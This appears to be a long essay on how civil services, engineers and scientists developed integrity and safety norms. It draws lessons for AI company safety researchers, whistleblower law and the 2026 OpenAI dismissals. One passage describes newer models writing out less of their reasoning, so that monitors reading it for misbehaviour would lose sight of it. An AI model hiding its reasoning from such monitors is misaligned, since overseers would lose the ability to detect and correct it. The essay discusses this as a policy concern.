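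Moreira and Pérez studied the same law in the customs service and got a less encouraging result. They compared the 11 customs districts that had to use examinations with smaller districts that did not, from the 1870s to 1893. The examinations did attract better-qualified people. Recruits to posts that required an examination were 9 percentage points more likely to have come from a professional occupation and 11 points less likely to have come from unskilled work or no work. Turnover also fell. In the comparison group, 47% of employees left within two years, and the reform cut that figure by 12.6 points, or 27%. If people kept leaving at those rates, about 43% of a reformed district's staff would still be there after four years, compared with 28% in the other districts.

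But the reformed districts did not collect detectably more revenue for each dollar they spent, although the Civil Service Commission had claimed, with no clear basis, a saving of about a quarter. One likely reason is that the act exempted jobs paying less than $900 a year, and politicians moved their patronage to those jobs. Employees in reformed districts became 18 percentage points more likely to hold an exempt post, when fewer than 15% had held one before. The customs chiefs remained political appointees, and under one of them, at Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts that required an examination fell from 21 to 3.

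The two American studies conflict less than they seem to. With only 11 reformed districts, Moreira and Pérez could rule out only a rise in revenue of more than 21%, so they could have missed a gain as large as the one in the post offices. Revenue per dollar is also a poor measure of honesty, since an official who stops overcharging importers brings in less.

Patronage also affected the most senior officials. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, followed 456 governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966, excluding India, which had its own ministry. Until 1930 the minister for the colonies could appoint whomever he liked. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers lasted about three years and governors served six-year terms, so a governor often gained or lost a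 connection mid-term. This let Xu compare the same man in the same colony under different ministers.

Connected governors earned 10% more because ministers sent them to better-paid colonies. They also raised 4% less revenue a year. Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* attributes most of the shortfall to tax exemptions for the settler elite. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. The reform included no examination for governors. Higher taxes do not necessarily benefit people under colonial rule, so the revenue gap is better evidence that connected governors worked less hard for their employer than that they governed worse.

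Rauch and Evans (1999), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, took a broader but weaker approach. They collected 126 questionnaires from experts on 35 developing countries, asking how each government had hired, promoted and paid its economic officials between 1970 and 1990. They compared the answers with ratings of corruption and red tape that consultancies sell to investors. Merit recruitment was the most important feature for good ratings, followed by promotion from within and stable careers, after allowing for income, education and ethnic diversity. They could not establish that competitive salaries helped. The link held for the ratings of two of the three consultancies. One of those ratings partly measured how officials got their jobs, which would produce some of the agreement by itself. Experts may also remember hiring as fairer in countries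 that they know did well.

### Which changes mattered most

The three services did not go through the same reforms, and the differences help to narrow down the causes.

| | British India | Britain | US post offices and customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pay | Large rises under Cornwallis | Salaries replaced fees, mostly before 1854 | No clear change in post offices |
| Entrance examinations | From 1855, long after the ban on presents | Mostly open from 1870 | From 1883, for some posts |
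| Shared schooling | Haileybury, 1806–58 | Elite schools, Oxford and Cambridge | None |
| Secure careers | Yes | Yes, even under patronage | Fewer departures after elections |
| Outside scrutiny | Parliament and ministers | Parliament and its auditor | A bipartisan commission |

Higher pay was probably essential in Bengal, where nobody could live decently on an official salary, but the American post offices improved without it. Pay seems to matter much less once an honest official can support a family on it. This would also explain why Rauch and Evans found no clear effect of higher pay, though their measure of pay was rough.

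People who were at school together may disapprove of bribes and still give one another jobs, so shared schooling could help or harm a civil service. Haileybury may have given its graduates a reputation to protect, as many people at the time believed. But colonial governors who were connected to the minister, for example by having attended the same school, got better postings and raised less revenue.

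The evidence on examinations is harder to reconcile. In international comparisons, merit recruitment matters most. Demmke (2020), in *Public Administration Reform over Time*, doubts that bureaucratic rules in general made officials more honest but makes an exception for merit recruitment, citing work by Carl Dahlström and colleagues that used experts' answers about 52 countries. In the post offices, however, the gains came mainly from job security.

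Moreira and Pérez offer a way to reconcile the two. They point out that the Pendleton Act gave nobody tenure. Managers could still dismiss officials for belonging to the wrong party, and general protection against unfair dismissal came only in 1912. But managers could no longer give the vacancies to friends, so they had much less reason to create them. An examination can therefore protect current officials even if it is mediocre at selecting new ones. In comparisons between countries, this would appear as an effect of merit recruitment.

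Every reform involved outside scrutiny, so the effect of that scrutiny is hard to isolate. The mail clerks counted errors in both reformed and unreformed cities, so counting alone did not produce the difference between them. But none of these services reformed itself. The East India Company's directors tried to reform its service in 1765 and failed, and Parliament succeeded partly because the Company needed Parliament's money.

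### Sweden and the case for changing everything at once

Some political scientists think that listing separate measures is the wrong way to understand reform. At the start of the nineteenth century, Swedish officials often held several posts at once, bought their jobs from the previous holders and lived partly on fees from the public. The political scientist Bo Rothstein, quoted in a thesis published by the Swedish aid-research group EBA (2016), has called Sweden at that time "thoroughly corrupt". It is now among the least corrupt countries in the world.

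Rothstein explains corruption as a problem of collective action. An official who refuses bribes while his colleagues take them loses money and changes nothing, much like a researcher who refuses to approve a model that someone else will approve. One new rule won't alter what he expects his colleagues to do, but many changes at once might, and Rothstein argues that Sweden had such a "big bang" in the mid-nineteenth century. The state required parishes to provide elementary schools in 1842, ended the nobility's last formal claims to high office in 1845 and abolished the guilds in 1846. In the 1860s it passed a new criminal code that covered misconduct by officials, and replaced a parliament of four estates with two elected chambers. Rothstein and Jan Teorell (2015) drew on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities share resources to add a theory of how people who profit from a bad system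 can agree to change it.

The usual alternative is to appoint a powerful and honest supervisor. The EBA thesis argues that this assumes the main problem is already solved, since a corrupt country has trouble finding such a person. Smaller reforms also have a discouraging record. *An 'Institution-First' Conception of Public Integrity* (Kirby 2018) cites a review by Rothstein and Marcus Tannenberg, which found that almost 25 years of research had not identified a single aid initiative that significantly reduced corruption in recipient countries.

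Still, the reforms took more than twenty years, which is slow for a big bang. *Anti-corruption Reform*, Sundell's EBA thesis (2016), treats the choice between evolution and a big bang as an open question and tests it against Swedish history. Political change may have come first. Sweden lost Finland to Russia, deposed its king and adopted a new constitution in 1809, and *Reflections on the Revolution in Sweden* (Bågenholm 2014) examines how far the liberal opposition of the 1830s and 1840s pushed for a modern administration. Liberals who won power could have produced both the reforms and the honest officials, but it is very hard to tell from one country whether they did.

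The American post offices are evidence against the strong version of Rothstein's argument, because a limited change in 23 cities improved the service while the rest of American politics stayed much the same. Fewer misdirected letters do not show that bribery fell, though, and all three histories fit a weaker version, that partial reforms failed when they left people an easy way around them. The Company's staff promised to refuse presents while they still had to trade for a living, British patrons nominated the candidates for the new tests, and American politicians filled the jobs that paid under $900.

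### What honest administration cost

An examination can treat every candidate fairly and still exclude most people. In Macaulay's scheme for India, Latin and Greek together carried 1,500 marks, while Sanskrit and Arabic together carried 750. Candidates had to travel to London. Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to pass, in 1863, but in the 1870s the government lowered the maximum age to 19, which made the journey and the preparation harder. Indians made up only about 5% of the service during the First World War, and the government held no examination in India until 1922. In Britain, the papers suited men from the public schools and the old universities, much the same class that patronage had favoured, though its members could now say that they had earned their places.

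The American examinations were more practical. Would-be clerks did arithmetic and bookkeeping, and the commission said that an ordinary school education was enough. But Bohanon and Horowitz point out in *The Pendleton Act of 1883 reformed civil service* that patronage had also created jobs for African Americans, whose votes the Republican party wanted. Aneja and Xu found no increase in the share of non-white recruits in the post offices after the reform. From 1914 applicants had to attach a photograph, and because managers could choose among the top three scorers, they could easily pass over Black candidates while following the rules.

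Secure officials may also become slow and timid. Rauch and Evans acknowledge the argument that people who can't easily be dismissed have less reason to work hard, and that examinations can shield insiders from competition. Demmke lists rigidity and a lack of innovation among the reasons governments began to abandon the traditional model. The post offices became more productive with secure staff, which is some evidence against the complaint. But sorting mail is routine work in which experience helps a great deal, so it is a poor guide to how secure officials handle new decisions, when doing nothing is often safest for their careers.

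The most serious drawback was that honest officials could serve unjust ends efficiently. Salaried officials in Bengal ran the government's opium monopoly, which auctioned the drug in Calcutta to merchants who smuggled it into China. Sir Richard Temple, who had trained at Haileybury, imported huge amounts of rice during the Bihar famine of 1873–74. Few people died, but his superiors and the press attacked him for the expense. When famine struck southern India a few years later, the government sent him to save money, and he cut the daily ration for labourers on relief works to a pound of grain. More than five million people died in that famine. Temple needed no bribe to cut the ration, because his government wanted savings and he had learned from Bihar that spending heavily to save lives brought criticism.

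Boo (2024), in *The Integrity Mismatch*, a study of British public life, says that definitions of integrity all concern how people act, not the results they pursue. Two officials can disagree about a policy and both behave with integrity. On this view, Temple may have had plenty of it. Kirby thinks conviction and consistency are not enough, since a Nazi officer could reflect carefully and sincerely believe in genocide. For Kirby, integrity belongs first to an institution, which must pursue a legitimate purpose by legitimate means, and an official has it only by supporting such an institution. His definition gives the better answer for colonial rule, but it makes integrity much harder to measure, because an auditor can check for missing rupees but not for a government's right to rule.

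### What private companies can copy

The East India Company's history has the clearest lesson for AI companies, because Cornwallis separated the Company's traders from its judges. Researchers who decide whether a model is safe to release usually own shares in the company that wants to release it, which is a kind of private trade. The company could pay them well in cash instead. It could also give the job of appointing and promoting them to a board that the product managers don't control, as the British government did for its governors in 1930.

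Job security would be easy to copy too. Postal workers made fewer mistakes once elections no longer threatened their jobs. For a safety team, the equivalent threat is a new chief executive or a delayed launch. A company could agree that only an outside panel may dismiss the team's members. This protection would have to cover the head of the team and everyone who does the work, whatever their job title. Otherwise managers could move the testing to unprotected staff, as politicians did with customs work.

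Some rules are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Rauch and Evans favour merit recruitment partly because anyone can find out whether an official passed the examination, while only a determined and honest supervisor can find out whether he took a bribe. An AI company could likewise show an auditor that no member of its safety team held shares or reported to a product manager, but it would have far more trouble proving that the team had used good judgement.

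AI companies also lack other conditions that helped these reforms. Parliament and Congress could impose rules on unwilling officials, whereas a company's directors mostly answer to shareholders who profit from a quick release. Post offices faced little competition, and a colonial government slowed down by an independent appointments board would not soon have lost its taxpayers to a rival empire. But an AI company that gives its safety staff real independence may lose customers to one that doesn't.

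Companies should also be wary of copying the civil service's idea of duty. Boo describes public servants as having to carry out politicians' choices faithfully. They may advise against a policy, but must implement it if it is lawful. The justification is that voters can remove the politicians who chose it. The public does not elect an AI company's chief executive, and Kirby leaves companies out of his account partly because they claim no right to rule. A researcher who accepted the British idea of duty would warn her managers candidly if a model was dangerous, but would still help to release it if the release was lawful.

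## Whether an employed researcher can put safety before the employer

A researcher with a stricter idea of duty would refuse to help release a dangerous model, even if the release was lawful. Doctors and lawyers seldom had to defy an employer in this way while their professions were forming, because most of them worked for themselves. A frontier AI researcher has one employer, which pays her, decides when she can sell her shares and owns the computers she needs. Engineers have worked in similar conditions for more than a century, so their history is a better guide.

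### The engineers' revolt

The United States had about 7,000 engineers in 1880 and 136,000 in 1920, and large companies employed many of the newcomers. In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), the historian Edwin Layton described reformers who tried to make the profession independent of business. One of them, Morris Cooke, ran Philadelphia's public works from 1911 to 1915 and challenged the local electricity company over its prices. He struggled to find expert witnesses because so many leading engineers worked for utilities.

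The reformers mostly failed. Executives held many senior positions in the engineering societies, and the electrical engineers' code of 1912 made protecting the interests of a client or employer a member's first professional obligation. In 1920 reformers helped found a national federation of engineering societies, with Herbert Hoover as president. A year later the federation published a study that attributed more than half of the waste in American industry to management, which annoyed its more business-minded members. Hoover left to join the cabinet, and the movement had faded by the mid-1920s.

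Layton thought the usual engineering career explained this. Successful engineers became managers, so a young engineer who defied management was defying the people he hoped to join. The sociologist Peter Meiksins (1988) later argued that ordinary employed engineers cared more about their pay and status than about the reformers' ideals, so the alliance between them was weak. Both explanations could apply to frontier AI researchers, who may hope to run a team or found a company, and who often own shares in their employer.

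### The Quebec Bridge and the iron ring

On 29 August 1907 a half-built railway bridge near Quebec City collapsed into the St Lawrence River, killing 75 workers. Engineers on site had noticed days earlier that some steel members were bending. One of them, Norman McLure, took a train to New York to tell Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, who was in poor health and supervised the work from there. Cooper telegraphed the bridge company in Pennsylvania to add no more load. The message did not reach the site in time, and the bridge fell that afternoon.

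A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the company's chief designer. It also criticised the bridge's owners for not appointing an experienced bridge engineer as their chief engineer, which left the work poorly supervised. McLure did what a conscientious employee should do, but he had to travel to another country to find someone who would order a halt.

In 1922 Herbert Haultain, a mining professor in Toronto, proposed a ceremony to give Canadian engineers a shared sense of duty. Rudyard Kipling wrote the text, and the first engineers took part in 1925. They promise not to let bad workmanship pass, and wear an iron or steel ring on the little finger of their working hand. The first rings were not made from the wreckage of the bridge, despite a popular legend. Nobody has measured whether the ring changes how engineers behave. A daily reminder might help a little, since the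 Dutch bank advisers behaved better when a customer mentioned their oath, but it would not have got Cooper's telegram to the site any faster.

### When public safety came first

American engineering codes put the public first only gradually. In 1947 a joint council of engineering societies told engineers to have "due regard" for public safety. In 1974 it told them to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", and the main societies adopted similar wording over the following years. The National Society of Professional Engineers also requires members to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if a superior overrules them in a way that endangers life.

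A professional code had already proved little help to three engineers at BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system. They thought the automatic train controls were unsafe, but their managers took no action. The engineers went to an outside consultant and then to a member of BART's board, who made their concerns public. BART traced the complaint to them and fired them in March 1972. That October, within a month of the system's opening, a fault in the controls sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people.

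The engineers sued. The IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, told the court that an engineer's contract should include an implied duty to protect the public, so that an employer could not dismiss an engineer for fulfilling it. The court never ruled on this, because the engineers settled for about $75,000. They had weakened their case by at first denying their part in the complaint when managers questioned them. The IEEE gave them an award in 1978 but had been unable to get their jobs back.

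### The night before Challenger

The best-documented conflict between engineers and managers took place on 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to fill a gap, and the forecast for the Florida launch site was below freezing.

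Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had been worried for a year. After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), he found that a large amount of hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints. In July 1985 he warned Thiokol's management in a memo that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but Boisjoly complained that the team got too little support.

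On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol then conferred in private for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers voted to launch without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

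The engineers had better evidence than they presented. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals and left out most of the flights without damage. The presidential commission on the accident looked at all 24 flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues (1989) later used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was about 13% at 31°F, compared with 2% at 60°F.

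Boisjoly gave his memos to the commission. Thiokol kept him on its payroll but largely excluded him from redesigning the joint, and some colleagues and neighbours shunned him. Within months he went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress, and he never returned. He sued Thiokol and lost, and later lectured on ethics and consulted on engineering failures. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified. A member of Congress then proposed to bar the company from future NASA contracts, and Thiokol put McDonald in charge of the redesign.

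### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years researching NASA's records, and her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers gradually came to accept damage to the joint's rings. The disaster is usually blamed instead on managers who overruled their engineers. The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose some rubber and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers widened their definition of acceptable to include it, so each safe return became a reason to approve the next launch.

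Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in it by repeatedly recommending launch with a joint that did not work as designed. By January 1986 NASA's rules required quantitative evidence from anyone who wanted to stop a flight. The engineers had a strong suspicion and an incomplete chart, and Vaughan argued that the managers who rejected their advice were following the rules.

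Boisjoly's memo shows that not everybody had got used to the damage, and Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice without new data. But NASA's later history supports Vaughan. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had been falling off shuttles for years, and different managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

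The two accounts call for different remedies. If managers simply overruled the engineers, protecting people who object might be enough. If Vaughan is right, engineers also need to set a limit before anyone is waiting for a launch, and somebody other than the launch managers has to decide on exceptions. In 1985 NASA put a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, but the manager in charge of the boosters waived it for every flight that followed.

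These cases suggest that a safety norm can survive a conflict with an employer only if engineers have a duty stated in advance, somewhere to report a danger, protection from dismissal, and work to go to afterwards. McLure had nobody nearby to tell, the BART engineers had no protection from dismissal, and Boisjoly had a code that put the public first but no agreed temperature limit.

### A duty stated in advance

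Under the ACM's code of ethics, the public good is always a computing professional's primary consideration. Like the engineers' rule, the code doesn't specify which test result should stop a launch. The companies' safety frameworks are more specific, but they commit the company, not the individual researcher.

California's SB 53 has indirectly made safety frameworks useful to researchers by making a large developer's framework binding. An employee who sees her company break its framework can therefore report a breach of state law, as *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explains (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Reporting a breach is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous. However, the company can still rewrite the framework first.

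AI companies also seem vulnerable to the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If each new model revealed slightly less of its reasoning than the last and caused no disaster, companies could end up releasing models that nobody can monitor without ever deciding to. A rule against hiding the reasoning would be like a temperature limit. In 2026 some researchers at OpenAI tried to get companies to agree on such a rule, and three of the researchers later lost their jobs.

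### Who the law protects

A researcher who wants to report a danger now has some legal protection, depending on where she works and what she does.

| | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California staff who assess or manage risk | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague in a risk role who can act on it | January 2026 |
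| California's general labour law | All employees in California | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | Government, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act | Older law, covering SB 53 since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Staff whose contracts fall under EU law | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public mainly as a last resort | August 2026 for the AI Act |
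| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor | Congress has not passed it |

Large developers in California must also let risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update those who do every month on its response. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks. Neither system generally covers Google DeepMind's London staff, though a 1998 British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety.

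California's SB 53 leaves a large gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who fears that a model she trains could kill ten people therefore has no protection unless she can point to a broken law. The bill in Congress would protect a warning about any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, a phrase that federal law has used for government employees for decades.

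SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. A dismissed employee only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Congress has been slow to protect AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) records no further action by June 2026. That month, he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill's future was uncertain after the midterm elections.

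If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may have a better chance then, because Democrats will control both chambers and the new members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that he wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers. President Trump could still veto the bill, though it has had Republican sponsors from the start.

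### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni of OpenAI helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

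Balesni's colleague Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the report's source. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their phones, and found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. The company dismissed all three on 1 October.

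OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman added that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

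The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and reported the incident herself. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

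Critics took the researchers' side. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the accusations "now seem to be false", and that OpenAI had probably punished people close to the leak to make a point. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, which could mean either that it is protecting a real secret or that its case is weak. The researchers also have obvious reasons to describe themselves as whistleblowers.

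SB 53 might help Balesni more than Korbak. Balesni took his concerns to people inside the company who could act on them. The law protects this if he worked in a risk role in California and reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic risk. But it does not list outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to, so Korbak needed OpenAI's permission to talk to METR, and he and OpenAI disagree about what that permission covered. He now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. He also says that former colleagues have become afraid to raise safety concerns. If so, the dismissals have weakened the norm of speaking up at OpenAI, whatever the real reason for them.

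### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to keep some things secret, including safety. A stolen design could let a careless company or a hostile government build a model it could not have built alone. Weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The EU's code of practice requires companies to guard their models against insiders.

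Even a well-meant leak can do harm. Revealing that a dangerous technique works may encourage other companies to try it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report about Astra "confused", but he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A sincere researcher can also be wrong about a danger. And a company can't really keep secrets if it lets every employee decide which ones the public should know.

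These are good arguments against leaking to reporters, but they are much weaker against telling a regulator or a vetted evaluator who is also bound to secrecy. Nuclear plants have secrets that would help a saboteur, yet since 1978 federal law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems to the regulator. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but lets its own employees withhold some categories of information, including model architectures. With a rule like that, staff at least know in advance what they may share. But the architecture may be what makes a model hard to monitor, so somebody outside the company needs to be able to see it.

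Companies also have good ways to find out who has talked. Alexander warns that they look for people who opened a leaked document unusually often, and that an employee who complains internally before going outside is easy to identify. The BART engineers were caught after doing much the same thing. Researchers who follow the usual advice to raise a concern with their manager first may therefore need legal protection from that moment. SB 53 gives this protection to the people it covers.

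### Work to go to afterwards

Until 2024, OpenAI could take back shares from departing employees who refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreements that Saunders and others faced also forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause allowing it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI this power. The company dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises.

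The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise risks with boards, regulators and independent experts. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on risk from reporting to the authorities, but it doesn't give anyone a general right to criticise a former employer in public.

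AI researchers have far better prospects than Boisjoly had, because they can usually find another job quickly. METR has since hired Greenblatt. But a non-profit is unlikely to match a frontier company's pay, and another frontier company may not want someone with a reputation for objecting. Unvested shares are also hard to replace. Suppose OpenAI dismisses a researcher with a salary of $400,000 and $1.5 million of shares due to vest within the year, and she finds a new job after three months. Grassley's bill would entitle her to twice her lost pay, which would be $200,000 unless a court also counted the shares.

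Allan McDonald's experience suggests another form of protection. Thiokol took away his job, then gave him a better one because Congress threatened the company's contracts with NASA. The American government also buys from AI companies, so its agencies could refuse to deal with any that punish staff for reporting a danger.

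## Whether competing scientists can agree to hold back

A researcher who persuades her own company to drop a dangerous project has achieved little if a rival then finishes it. Under some safety norms, researchers are expected to give up work or keep results to themselves while competitors remain free to carry on. Scientists have tried this kind of restraint several times since 1939, and how well it worked depended largely on who could break the agreement, who would notice, and what scientists lost by waiting.

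### The physicists' secret

In December 1938 German chemists found that neutrons, particles from the core of an atom, could split uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, immediately saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and might power a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!"

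Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He began cautiously, explaining that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results and that he would cable if they decided anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March 1939 the French group reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a second attempt that came close to succeeding. The Columbia physicists held back their own papers, and on 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

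Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If another group published first, his own might lose the credit and then its research money. A misleading news report had also convinced him that the Americans were already publishing. As far as he knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have influenced him more. Joliot later told Szilard that he accepted a pact in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work.

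One refusal was enough to defeat the plan. The next French paper, in April, estimated that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and it prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

A year later the physicists succeeded. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the editors of scientific journals on behalf of a new committee. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, the committee decided which to hold back, and Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history, calls the system purely voluntary and very successful. A physicist who refused to cooperate would have had trouble finding an American journal to print his paper.

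The physicists withheld some important results. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it, and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that reactors could make the element now called plutonium. But two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making it that June, because they hadn't seen its connection to bombs.

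It's hard to say how much Szilard's efforts mattered. Katja Grace, whose conclusions appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015), thinks they probably slowed the German project, but perhaps without much effect, since the project fell far behind for other reasons. The silence also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that nuclear papers had vanished from foreign journals and wrote to Stalin to recommend building a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

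The physicists also withheld only their results. They continued the work, and many went on to build the bomb. Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* notes that only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project once the Nazi threat had ended. The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals can keep a secret from a common enemy, but not that they can give up a dangerous technology.

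### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford and some colleagues worried that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks.

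The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite many protests. Since nobody inspected laboratories, this can only mean that nobody is known to have broken it. But few laboratories had mastered the technique, the delay lasted about seven months, and an academic biologist could gain little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it.

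Some of the scientists' competition continued through patents. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and that the pause made it harder to decide who had invented what.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 participants agreed to match precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would not go ahead at all. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, turned much of this into guidelines. *Pathogen Security* explains that these govern all recombinant DNA work at any institution that takes federal money for it. One biologist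 who failed to follow them could therefore put a whole university's grants at risk.

People did break the guidelines. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the journal Science reported the breach. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's permission, and lost federal grants as a result.

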